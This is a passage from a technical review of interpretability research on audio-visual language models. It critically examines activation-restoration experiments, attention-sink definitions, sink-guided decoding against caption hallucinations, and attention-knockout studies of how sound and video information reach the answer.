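The control clearly favours restoring states before attention, but when Jung and colleagues repeated their main experiment with states restored after attention, the results barely changed. Restoring all the video tokens in the same model gave an IE_clean of 9.61 in both versions, and an IE_corrupt of 5.28 in one and 5.29 in the other. For video-SALMONN-o1, the figures were 35.55 and 33.18 both times. It is odd that the location makes a twentyfold difference in the control and almost none in the main experiment.

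The stated reason for the control doesn't explain this either. If the experiment had restored the token's complete state after attention, the text tokens would have missed it in that layer but could have read it in the next one. In a model with 28 layers, a one-layer delay shouldn't reduce the effect from 63.72 to 3.01.

Both results make sense if restoring "after the attention block" means restoring only that block's output, the term a in the equation for a layer, and leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. In the three-token example, the attention output of v2 in the clean run was (0.4, 0.6). Its starting state, (1, 0), is the same with or without sound, so adding the clean output gives the clean state, (1.4, 0.6). The feed-forward block then has a clean input, so its output is clean too. Restoring the attention output in every layer therefore keeps the token's state clean throughout,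 just as restoring the state before attention would.

The same procedure does not restore the audio token's clean state. The token starts at (0, 1) in the clean run but at (0, 0) when the sound is removed. Adding its clean attention output of (0.4, 0.6) therefore gives (0.4, 0.6) instead of the clean state, (0.4, 1.6). The token still lacks the sound information it started with in the clean run, which would explain why the control recovered so little.

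This reading also predicts that restoring only the feed-forward output will change the main results, because the attention output stays damaged. As predicted, IE_clean for all the video tokens fell from 9.61 to 4.68 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. If the reading is right, restoring before attention is still a sound choice, but the matching results after attention add no independent support because they come from the same experiment done in another way.

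Restoring every layer at once may also produce a larger effect than the sum of the layers' individual effects. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several neighbouring layers together with restoring each one alone and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, the peak joint effect was 1.4 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, and 1.75 times for windows of five. Restored layers may keep damaged information from reaching one another, or they may have a combined effect that none has alone. This matters less for Jung and colleagues' main purpose, comparing groups of tokens, than for finding the important layers. To find those layers, they used a moving window of ten layers.

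### Ways to damage the input

Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's word embeddings. Much weaker noise barely hurt the predictions, which left almost nothing to restore. But strong noise produces vectors unlike any in the model's training, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts more than the fact the noise is meant to remove. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the right name put 0.58 of their attention on it in intact sentences. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads' attention to "Mary" fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on "John".

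Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing the key words with similar ones to adding noise. For example, they replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so the model processes an ordinary sentence with a different answer. The choice of method can change the conclusion. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak that Meng and colleagues had found in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

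Noise caused more trouble in models with images than in text models, where it usually affects fewer than five tokens. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to the words that refer to the image, such as "this building", and to the image tokens, of which there were 576 in LLaVA and 729 in a multimodal version of Phi-2. Restoring the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks then recovered no causal states, even with ten layers restored at once. They concluded that the model was too badly damaged to repair, so they instead replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which let the model answer without the picture.

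Later experiments suggest that adding noise to images can sometimes work. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports applying strong noise to all visual tokens in four model families and measuring the effect of restoring single components. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compares noise with matched pairs of safe and unsafe images. Noise gave a weaker contrast, but where it changed the model's verdict, restoring the last token pointed to layers 45, 19 and 24 in three models, compared with 44, 18 and 26 for the image pairs. The last token is an easier target than the ones Basu and colleagues were looking for, because all the information needed for the answer has to reach it.

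Zeroing the raw audio or visual input damages only that modality. The encoder still produces the usual number of tokens, so every saved state has a matching position in the damaged run. Because the zeros pass through the encoder first, the language model receives something closer to silence or a blank picture than to random vectors. Changing the question, as Basu and colleagues did, wouldn't help to trace sound into video tokens, because it leaves both the sound and the picture intact.

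Silence may carry some information about the sound, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a neutral input that carries none. A silent video of a moving mouth could make "whispering" or "eating" more likely than the picture alone would suggest. In image experiments, the choice of replacement image can also matter. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), restoring all the text tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B recovered the right answer in about 95 per cent of cases for questions about relations between objects, whether the damaged image was noise, black or white. For recognising objects, the figure was 81.9 per cent with noise and 91.7 per cent with black or white.

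Jung and colleagues checked their results with two other kinds of damage, adding noise to the raw input and replacing the encoder's output vectors with their average, and report that the overall pattern held. They didn't try swapping in a soundtrack from another clip, which would be the closest equivalent to Zhang and Nanda's word replacement. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) does this for pictures, replacing a puppy with a goat. Swapping the soundtrack would keep the input realistic, but the wrong answer in the damaged run could come from either the new soundtrack or the picture, which would make IE_corrupt harder to interpret.

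### Sufficient, but only in a damaged run

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring clean states tests whether those states are sufficient to bring a behaviour back. To test whether they are necessary, a researcher has to copy damaged states into a clean run instead, and the two tests can give opposite results.

Suppose the last token can get information about the cough from either the audio tokens or the video tokens. With the sound zeroed, restoring the video tokens' states recovers the answer, but copying damaged video states into an intact run doesn't change the answer. A high indirect effect therefore shows that the restored states contain the information in a usable form. Other tests, such as attention knockout, are needed to determine whether the model normally uses it.

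Restoration can miss transfer when the answer depends on both the audio and video tokens. If the video tokens contain information about the cough that helps only when the audio tokens are intact, restoring the video tokens alone recovers nothing. A low indirect effect is therefore poor evidence that no information moved from the audio tokens to the video tokens.

The restored run also combines states that no real clip would produce together, since its audio tokens represent silence while its video tokens carry traces of a cough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, lists such mismatches among the general limits of patching, along with redundant circuits that can replace one another. It recommends combining restoration with ablation, new test examples and control runs that restore unrelated states.

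Jung and colleagues include a control that restores randomly chosen tokens from the same modality and the same clean run as the tokens of interest. This can show that some tokens hold more transferred information than others. But random video tokens may also hold information from the audio, in which case restoring them should help too. To test whether any information crossed between modalities, the control would need states with no access to the audio, such as those of the first window.

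## Where restoration finds the transferred information

Restoring all the video tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 9.61 percentage points of the original answer's probability, compared with 63.72 points for restoring the audio tokens. Jung and colleagues restored smaller groups of video tokens to find which ones held the information from the sound.

### Object tokens or sink tokens

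They tested two hypotheses, both from research on models that combine images and text. One is that information about an object collects in the tokens that cover it. Information about a dog's bark would then be mainly in the video tokens that show the dog, and information about how the dog looks would be mainly in the audio tokens from when it barks. To find these object tokens, they used one model that outlines objects in video and another that detects when a sound occurs.

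The other hypothesis is that the information collects in sink tokens, which often lie on the background. It draws on *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-language model. In a typical image, the vision encoder produces vectors with unusually large norms for three to five patches. These are the sinks, and the language model gives each of them about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model without letting them exchange information, then converted the results into words. For pictures of cats, the sinks produced many more cat-related words than the other tokens did. A model that received only the sinks did well on questions about the whole image, while removing the sinks helped with questions about details.

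These sinks form inside the vision encoder, which receives no sound. Every patch there can attend to the whole image and so gather a summary of it. Luo and colleagues also found that these sinks differ from those that form in the language model. In LLaVA, the encoder's sinks have their largest values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while the language model's sinks have theirs in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Jung and colleagues looked for sinks that form in the language model, so the evidence that sinks summarise images supports their hypothesis only indirectly.

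### What counts as a sink

*See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that visual sinks in several multimodal models have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that marks the beginning of the text. These dimensions stay the same when developers train a text model to handle images. Jung and colleagues therefore took them from the language model underlying each audio-visual model. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, they are 458 and 2570. A token with hidden state x at the start of a layer gets the score

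φ(x) = the larger of |RMSNorm(x)[458]| and |RMSNorm(x)[2570]|

RMSNorm rescales the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A token is a sink in that layer if its score is at least 25. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the dimensions are 318 and 1874, and the threshold is 20.

The number of sinks varies a lot between layers and rises sharply in the deeper ones. Jung and colleagues therefore counted the layers in which each token passed the test:

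s(j) = number of layers in which token j is a sink

They ranked the tokens by this count and kept the top half, third or quarter of the input length. When they kept the top half, 603 of the 1,440 video tokens (42 per cent) counted as sinks.

That is a far larger group than the word "sink" suggests. Under the stricter test that Yoo and colleagues prefer, Qwen2.5-Omni typically has one sink per layer, nearly always the token at index 2. This token comes before the clip, so the causal mask prevents it from holding any audio or visual information. When Yoo and colleagues disabled the sink dimensions at the one strict sink, accuracy on AVHBench fell from 71.6 per cent to zero. When they instead disabled those dimensions at all the other tokens that passed the looser test, the kind Jung and colleagues use, accuracy was 71.1 per cent. The extreme values in those tokens evidently matter little for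 the answers, although the tokens' other dimensions may still hold useful information.

The looser test is also sensitive to its threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 25–33 per cent of tokens passed at a threshold of 20, depending on the benchmark, but only 6–8 per cent passed at a threshold of 30.

Defining sinks by attention picks out another group of tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, count an image token as a sink if it receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image and lies outside the object in question. They found at most a handful per image. In four image-language models, these sinks took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention to the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, measured by vector length. Removing their pull on attention changed accuracy by no more than three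 points. Gemma-4 was an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, its image sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output.

None of these experiments involved sound, but they show that sinks may pass on information in one model and almost none in another. The only model tested that uses a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, which is also behind Qwen2.5-Omni, had hardly any image sinks by this definition. The "sinks" in Jung and colleagues' results are best understood as tokens that often have large values in two particular dimensions, whether or not they attract much attention.

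### Splitting the sinks by who attends to them

Jung and colleagues next looked at where each sink's attention comes from. The modality dominance score (MDS) of sink i in one layer is

MDS(i) = (V(i) − A(i)) / (V(i) + A(i))

where V(i) is the average attention that the sink receives from video tokens, and A(i) is the average it receives from audio tokens. The score is 1 if only video tokens attend to the sink and −1 if only audio tokens do. They averaged it over layers and split each modality's sinks into two equal groups. The video sinks with the lower scores are the cross-modal sinks, and those with the higher scores are the unimodal sinks. For audio sinks, it is the other way round.

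Because the split always produces two equal groups, "cross-modal" is a relative label. The median score of video sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B is 0.45, and a sink with that score receives 2.6 times as much attention from the average video token as from the average audio token. The middle half of the scores spans 0.34, so at least three-quarters of the sinks score above 0.11, including at least half of those labeled "cross-modal". Those sinks still receive more attention from the average video token than from the average audio token.

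### What restoration recovered

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on audio-dominant clips, with the top half of tokens as sinks. IE_clean is the gain in the original answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Video tokens restored | Number | Share of video tokens | IE_clean | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 100% | 9.61 | 100% |
| Sinks | 603 | 42% | 6.24 | 65% |
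| Object tokens | 613 | 43% | 5.04 | 52% |
| Random tokens | 603 | 42% | 4.24 | 44% |
| Cross-modal sinks | 301 | 21% | 5.58 | 58% |
| Unimodal sinks | 301 | 21% | 0.65 | 7% |

Restoring random tokens recovered a share of the effect roughly proportional to their number. Restoring sinks recovered nearly 50% more than that, and restoring object tokens recovered an amount in between. The difference between the two kinds of sink was much larger. Cross-modal sinks make up a fifth of the video tokens, but restoring them recovered well over half of the effect, more than eight times as much as restoring the same number of unimodal sinks.

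The effects of cross-modal and unimodal sinks add up almost exactly to the effect of all the sinks (5.58 + 0.65 = 6.23). If the effects of the other tokens add up in the same way, the 837 non-sink video tokens account for the remaining 3.37 points. That is 0.40 points per hundred tokens, compared with 1.85 for cross-modal sinks and 0.22 for unimodal sinks. Unimodal sinks would then have a smaller effect per token than ordinary tokens, so being a sink can't be what matters most.

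Recovery is most clearly linked to attention from audio tokens. A useful control would split the ordinary tokens by how much attention they receive from audio tokens. If restoring the ordinary tokens that receive more attention also recovered more, the large values in dimensions 458 and 2570 would be irrelevant.

Jung and colleagues also restored all the video tokens in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The effect was largest in the middle of the network. Since tokens pass the sink test more often in deeper layers, a token may count as a sink because of its late states even though restoring its earlier states produces most of the effect.

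The other four models gave the same ranking of sinks, object tokens and random tokens at the top, but not further down:

| Model, audio-dominant clips | All video | Sinks | Object | Random | Cross-modal sinks | Unimodal sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 7.83 | 6.99 | 3.53 | 4.05 | 6.57 | 0.89 |
| video-SALMONN-o1 (7B) | 35.55 | 25.33 | 16.22 | 20.43 | 21.30 | 7.25 |
| video-SALMONN2+ (7B) | 6.45 | 4.79 | 3.78 | 4.21 | 4.16 | 2.32 |
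| video-SALMONN2+ (3B) | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.21 |

In all four models, object tokens recovered less than random tokens. The groups differ somewhat in size, but in video-SALMONN-o1 the object tokens recovered less even though there were more of them (852 against 818). This is good evidence against the object hypothesis for sound entering video tokens. The evidence for sinks is more uneven, with an advantage over random tokens that ranges from 14 per cent in the larger video-SALMONN2+ to 73 per cent in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni.

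### From picture to sound

For video-dominant clips, Jung and colleagues zeroed the picture and restored audio tokens:

| Model, video-dominant clips | All audio | Sinks | Object | Random | Cross-modal sinks | Unimodal sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 8.21 | 5.47 | 4.97 | 4.56 | 3.03 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 2.43 | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| video-SALMONN-o1 (7B) | 3.63 | 3.57 | 2.07 | 2.86 | 3.53 | −0.01 |
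| video-SALMONN2+ (7B) | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| video-SALMONN2+ (3B) | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The order is similar in the first three models, but most of the differences are smaller. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, cross-modal sinks recovered 1.6 times as much as unimodal ones. When only the top quarter of tokens counted as sinks, leaving 30 of each kind, the two kinds recovered almost the same amount, 1.45 and 1.27. In video-SALMONN-o1, by contrast, the cross-modal sinks recovered nearly the whole effect and the unimodal sinks recovered none of it.

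The results for the smaller video-SALMONN2+ are inconclusive, because restoring every audio token made the original answer slightly less likely and so left no positive effect to divide among groups of tokens. Jung and colleagues point to the small number of audio tokens, which is 60 in both video-SALMONN2+ models and 249 in Qwen2.5-Omni. In the 7-billion-parameter version, only nine tokens were sinks, and restoring them did better than restoring random tokens by 0.07 points, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

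The other measure, the fall in the wrong answer's probability, is larger for both Qwen models in this direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 13.63 points for all audio tokens, 8.54 for the sinks, and almost the same for object tokens, at 8.44. The evidence favoring sinks over object tokens is therefore stronger for sound information in video tokens than for picture information in audio tokens.

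### Restoring one token at a time

Choosing the groups in advance could hide important tokens that belong to neither. Jung and colleagues therefore took 100 samples, restored tokens one at a time in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and ranked them by their effect. On audio-dominant clips, sinks and object tokens together made up 71 per cent of the top 5 per cent of tokens and 77 per cent of the top 20 per cent. On video-dominant clips, they made up 88 and 84 per cent.

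Most tokens are sinks or object tokens, so a random selection would also produce high shares. Sinks make up 42 per cent of video tokens and object tokens 43 per cent, so the two groups together would cover 67 per cent if they overlapped by chance. The same calculation gives 83 per cent for audio tokens. The most influential tokens are therefore only slightly more likely than others to belong to one of the groups. If sinks tend to fall outside objects, the groups overlap less and the expected share for video tokens could be as high as 84 per cent, which is higher than the share measured in the check.

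The check also counts sinks and object tokens together, so it can't decide between the two hypotheses. A separate comparison is somewhat more informative. Restoring both groups together recovered 83 per cent of the full effect on audio-dominant clips, and restoring all the remaining tokens recovered 20 per cent.

### Other ways to damage the sound

Adding noise to the raw sound gave almost the same results as zeroing it. Replacing the audio encoder's output vectors with their average did not:

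| Video tokens restored, Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | IE_clean, sound zeroed | IE_clean, encoder output averaged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.61 | 6.7 |
| Object tokens | 5.04 | 4.1 |
| Sinks | 6.24 | 3.6 |
| Random tokens | 4.24 | 3.3 |
| Cross-modal sinks | 5.58 | 3.2 |
| Unimodal sinks | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With averaged vectors, object tokens recovered more than sinks on audio-dominant clips, and sinks recovered little more than random tokens. Restoring the sinks also made the wrong answer 0.2 points more likely. On video-dominant clips, sinks stayed ahead of object tokens, at 8.7 against 7.2. Jung and colleagues write that both alternatives agree with their findings, but the averaged-vector results contradict their ranking of sinks above object tokens on audio-dominant clips. The results do support the split between the two kinds of sink, since the cross-modal group still recovered five times as much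 as the other.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoration traces different information depending on which part of the input is corrupted. The same may be true here of replacing the audio with silence or an average sound. If so, part of the sinks' advantage could come from restoring information about whether there is a sound at all, rather than whether it is a cough or a whistle.

Another version of the experiment restored states after the feed-forward block. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the published table gives 5.05 points for the object tokens but only 4.68 for all the video tokens, which include the object tokens. A copying error seems the more likely explanation, because both figures for the object tokens, 5.05 for the original answer and 2.44 for the wrong one, exactly match the table for restoration after attention, while the other rows changed. The result could also be real, since restored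 tokens can work against one another. Sinks recovered 3.62 points in this version, and random tokens recovered 2.92.

### Position in the clip

The random tokens matched the sinks in number but not in position. The causal mask lets video tokens pick up sound only from earlier windows, so those in the first window hold none, while those in the last can have picked it up from four windows. If the sinks came later in the clip on average, they would outperform random tokens even without a special role. A fairer control would draw the random tokens from the same windows as the sinks.

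Position can also affect the split into cross-modal and unimodal sinks. Suppose a ten-second clip has five windows, each with 288 video tokens and 50 audio tokens, and every token divides its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens. No token is then special, but the scores still differ. The calculation here leaves out the system prompt and averages over all the tokens of a modality, giving a weight of zero to those that come too early to attend:

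| Video token in the middle of | MDS with even attention | Earlier windows with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Window 2 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Window 3 | −0.06 | 2 |
| Window 4 | −0.11 | 3 |
| Window 5 | −0.30 | 4 |

The score falls through the clip because a late video token has fewer video tokens after it that can attend to it, while the audio of its own window still follows it. Late video tokens, which have access to the most audio, therefore tend towards the cross-modal group. Video tokens from the first window tend towards the unimodal group, and they can't contain any audio information. This alone could explain part of the large difference between the groups. The effect would be much weaker if the averages included only tokens that are able to attend to the video token being scored.

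The mask has the opposite effect on audio sinks. No video token can attend to the audio of the last window, so sinks there always score −1 and count as unimodal, even though they can attend to the whole video. Position should therefore widen the difference between the groups on audio-dominant clips and narrow it on video-dominant ones. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B fits this prediction, with a ratio of more than eight on audio-dominant clips and 1.6 on video-dominant ones. But in video-SALMONN-o1 the unimodal audio sinks recovered nothing, which doesn't fit, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparing cross-modal and unimodal sinks within the same window would show how much position contributes.

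### Storage or relay

Jung and colleagues conclude that cross-modal sinks store the transferred information. But the modality dominance score measures which tokens attend to a sink, whereas a sink gains information by attending to other tokens. A video token gains audio information when its query matches the keys of earlier audio tokens, but it gets a cross-modal score when its key matches the queries of later audio tokens. A token could do one without the other, so it is puzzling that the score predicts the effect of restoration so well.

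One possible explanation is that the same tokens do both, and so store more audio information. Another is that a restored video token helps through the audio tokens. These start out damaged, but the model still updates them in every layer of the restored run. If they attend to the restored video token, they recover some of the missing audio information, and the question tokens can then get it from them. Restoring a video token that many audio tokens attend to would help the answer more, even if it held no more audio information than other video tokens.

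Suppose the three-token example has a further audio token, a2, after v2. The soundtrack is silent, so a2 starts with no sound, while the restored v2 has 0.6. If a2 gives v2 a weight of 0.5, a2 receives 0.3 of sound. The last token then gives v2 a weight of 0.1 and a2 a weight of 0.4, so it receives 0.06 of sound directly from v2 and 0.12 through a2, or 0.18 in total. If a2 had given v2 a weight of only 0.1, the total would have been 0.084. The higher weight more than doubles the recovery, even though v2 stores the same amount of sound in both cases. In an intact run, a2 would have its own sound from the start, and the path from v2 through a2 would matter much less.

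Ordinary restoration can't separate the two explanations because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a restored state affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this by giving each route its own copy of any shared component, so a changed input can enter one route without affecting the others. Meng and colleagues used a simpler method in GPT-2 XL, restoring a subject token's state but keeping that token's feed-forward outputs as they were in the damaged run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which showed that the effect had passed through the later feed-forward blocks.

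The same idea would work for sound and video:

1. Save every hidden state from a clean run and from a run with the sound zeroed, as before.
2. In the restored run, give the chosen video tokens their clean states in every layer.
3. Hold all other audio and video tokens at their states from the silenced run, so that they can't take up anything from the restored tokens.
4. Let the question tokens and the last token run freely, and measure the indirect effect.

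The question tokens could then receive the missing audio information only by attending directly to the restored tokens. Subtracting this direct effect from the ordinary restoration effect estimates how much information came through other tokens. If cross-modal sinks still recovered far more than unimodal sinks from the same windows, relay through the damaged tokens could not explain the difference. If the two recovered similar amounts, relay would explain most of the published difference.

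Even the direct effect depends on how strongly the question tokens attend to each group. To measure only what each group contains, researchers could train a simple classifier to identify the sound from that group's states alone. The clips would need identical pictures with different soundtracks, so that the classifier couldn't infer the sound from the picture.

### Steering captions towards cross-modal sinks

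Jung and colleagues also used their finding to reduce errors in captions. For example, a model that misidentifies a zebra's braying as barking may write that zebras are standing and a dog is barking in the background. They compared 70 such invented objects with 70 real ones, all from the second clause of a caption. When the model generated the words for real objects, cross-modal sinks received more attention than unimodal sinks in every layer. For the invented objects, attention to unimodal sinks was much higher and sometimes exceeded attention to cross-modal sinks.

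Their method, adaptive sink-guided decoding, runs the model twice for each new token of the caption. The first run is normal. The second changes the raw attention A to each sink:

cross-modal sinks: A + 0.6|A|

unimodal sinks: A − 0.6|A|

The method then mixes the two predictions:

log P = γ log P(adjusted) + (1 − γ) log P(normal)

The weight γ depends on the share of sink attention that goes to unimodal sinks. If that share is below 0.6, or if text receives more than half of the attention, the target for γ is zero. Otherwise, the target is 0.6 times the share. Smoothing γ over successive tokens prevents sudden jumps.

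As a test, they also reversed the signs so that the method favoured unimodal sinks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are correct with the share of labelled objects that the caption includes, so higher is better.

| Clips | Decoding | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentioned objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
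| VGGSound, animals | Normal | 48.21% | 37.13% | 55.24 |
| | Sink-guided | 36.91% | 34.15% | 52.44 |
| | Reversed | 46.83% | 41.74% | 49.14 |
| VGGSound, general | Normal | 30.70% | 20.67% | 58.69 |
| | Sink-guided | 29.65% | 21.74% | 55.81 |
| | Reversed | 33.39% | 24.50% | 54.31 |
| AudioSet | Normal | 8.92% | 10.93% | 69.73 |
| | Sink-guided | 8.54% | 10.20% | 72.98 |
| | Reversed | 9.65% | 10.59% | 71.32 |

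On the animal clips, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 11.3 points, but the hallucinated share of all mentioned objects fell by only 3.0 points, and F1 fell too. We would expect this pattern if the captions mentioned fewer objects, since each caption would then have fewer chances for error. In one published example, a lion roars while a pig oinks in the background, and the new caption mentions only the lion. On the general clips, the gains were small, and one of the two hallucination measures got worse.

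Reversing the signs made six of the nine figures worse than normal decoding and three better, including the share of animal captions with a hallucinated object. Jung and colleagues explain that extra attention to unimodal sinks does little harm when the model has firm evidence or is already hallucinating. The reversed version also intervenes at different moments, when attention to cross-modal sinks is high, so it isn't an exact opposite of the original method.

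The published counts also leave it unclear whether the explanation covers most of the hallucinations. Sound and picture disagreed in 272 of the 363 animal clips, which leaves 91 without a disagreement. The table lists 72 of the 175 captions with hallucinations as having such a disagreement, but the other 103 are more than those 91 clips could account for. The 72 may instead be the captions in which the disagreement produced the invented object. In that case, most of the hallucinations had another cause.

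The method works only for captioning, not for question answering in general. Finding the sinks and running the model twice make generation 3.7 times slower.

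## Which routes an answer needs

Attention knockout tests whether the model relies on transferred information when the clip is intact, which restoration can't show. Researchers leave the clip unchanged, cut some of the attention edges inside the model and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

### Cutting a route

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method with text models. A researcher picks a set of source tokens S, a set of target tokens T and a range of layers. In those layers, a change to the mask stops every target from reading any source:

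Mᵢⱼ = −∞ for every i in T and every j in S

As with the causal mask, the blocked weights become exactly zero. All other edges stay open. The result is the relative change in the probability of the answer that the model originally gave:

Δp = (p(knockout) − p(base)) / p(base)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is a change of −10 per cent, and the model would still give the same answer.

Blocking a single layer usually has little effect, because the same information can reach the target one layer earlier or later. Researchers therefore block several neighbouring layers at once, slide this window through the network and plot Δp against its central layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 11 layers and settled on seven. Windows of one or three layers gave shallow, noisy drops, while eleven gave drops so wide that it was hard to tell where a transfer ended. With a seven-layer window,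 a drop centred on layer 20 means that information important to the answer crossed somewhere between layers 17 and 23.

Blocking attention in a window of layers can't remove information that reached the target in earlier layers, because that information stays in the target's residual stream. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and it makes a large drop easier to interpret than a small one.

### From text to images and video

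Geva and colleagues first tested prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". In two text models, blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the kind of fact required evidently reached the last token before the fact itself did.

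Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), applied knockout to image-language models from the LLaVA family, blocking attention in windows of nine layers. They tested six kinds of question about photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the last token's attention to the image had a slight effect on one kind of question and almost none on the others. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average in the first few layers, and by a smaller amount around layer 10. The early drop came mostly from blocking attention to patches outside the relevant object, and the later one mostly from blocking attention to patches covering it. Blocking the last token's attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to 30 per cent.

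Image information therefore reached the answer mainly through the question's tokens. However, the sizes of the drops don't measure how much information each step carries. If nearly all of it goes from image to question to last token, cutting either step completely should cause similar drops. But a nine-layer window leaves the other 31 layers uncut, and the last token may have more chances to receive the information in those layers than the question tokens do.

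In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found the same two steps in video models without sound, preceded by an exchange of information between frames. They fine-tuned an image model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, on videos and then blocked attention between frames in the first half of its layers. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 18 to 61 per cent, depending on the task. In one example, the model had correctly described a purple sphere as moving right, but after the block it described the sphere as moving left. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) also used knockouts and found that the models extract video information mainly in early layers.

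Kim and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping only the edges that had seemed important and blocking all the others, including every edge from the last token to the video. With 42 per cent of the edges left, accuracy on TVBench, a set of questions about events in time, fell from 51.5 to 51.2 per cent. When they kept the same number of edges at random, it fell to 40.1 per cent. This is stronger evidence for the route through the question than a sliding window can give, because the last token had no direct access to the video in any layer.

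### Questions about who says what

Suharitdamrong and colleagues extended the method to models that also receive sound. They mainly studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They took eight tasks from AV-SpeakerBench and sorted them into five groups. The questions use a cue in one modality to pick out a moment, and the answer usually depends on the other modality at that moment. They ran the knockout experiments only on questions that the model had answered correctly.

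| Task group | Questions available | Typical question | Effect of blocking direct audio-video exchange | Main source for the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 201 | What does a man say just before putting on a jacket? | Substantial | Video and audio |
| Speaker detection | 427 | Does a man speak after a woman hands him a ring? | Substantial | Video and audio |
| Speaker recognition | 422 | Who speaks just before someone opens a notebook? | Small | Video |
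| Visual recognition | 410 | What is a man doing when he says a certain phrase? | Small | Video |
| Speech attributes | 621 | Which speaker is the quietest? | Small | Video |

(These counts add up to 2,081, although the published total is 2,281.)

Audio and video tokens exchange information directly in the early-to-middle layers, at about the same depth as video frames exchange information with each other. When the researchers blocked one direction at a time, most of the effect came from stopping audio tokens from reading video, rather than the other way round. They attribute this to the token order, which lets audio tokens read the frames from their own time window but doesn't let those frames read the audio.

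Blocking attention between different chunks of audio had little effect in any group. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder has already mixed the sounds within each chunk. But if the encoder processes each two seconds of audio separately, that mixing wouldn't carry information between chunks. It seems at least as likely that the question tokens take information from each chunk separately and combine it.

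In the middle layers, the question tokens take in information from both modalities, and in the late layers the last token takes in information from the question tokens. Blocking the question's attention to audio and video together produced large drops in every group, while blocking the last token's direct attention to them changed almost nothing. Blocking the question's attention to just one modality could have a modest effect. In speech recognition, blocking its attention to video caused a drop of about 10 per cent, or about 4 per cent when the model received half as many frames per second. The route stayed the same at half and double the usual frame rate, and with coarser pictures.

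Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that each modality contributes according to what the task requires. The results for speech attributes fit this conclusion less well. A model can identify "the man with glasses" from the picture, but it needs the soundtrack to tell who is quietest. Knockout measures what information the model used, which may differ from what the question requires. If the answer barely depends on the audio tokens, the model may be guessing from appearance.

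The sample also includes some lucky guesses, because restricting the experiment to correct answers doesn't remove them all. The model got 101 of the 201 speech recognition questions right (50.25 per cent). With four options per question, a model that knew 68 of the answers and guessed evenly on the other 133 would get about the same score, with about 33 answers correct by luck. Those 33 wouldn't depend on information about the clip reaching the last token, so lucky guesses probably make the drops look smaller.

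The same route appeared in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and in both sizes of video-SALMONN2+. It also appeared in all four models on WorldSense, a broader set of questions about videos with sound, although those curves are noisier because most task types have only 25 to 64 questions. The models aren't fully independent cases, since the 3-billion-parameter versions of the two families have sinks in the same hidden dimensions, which suggests that their underlying language models are closely related.

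### Through the correct option

The text after the clip contains the question and four lettered options. Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked these parts separately and found that the last token depended on the letter of the correct option, but not directly on the rest of the question or the letters of the wrong options.

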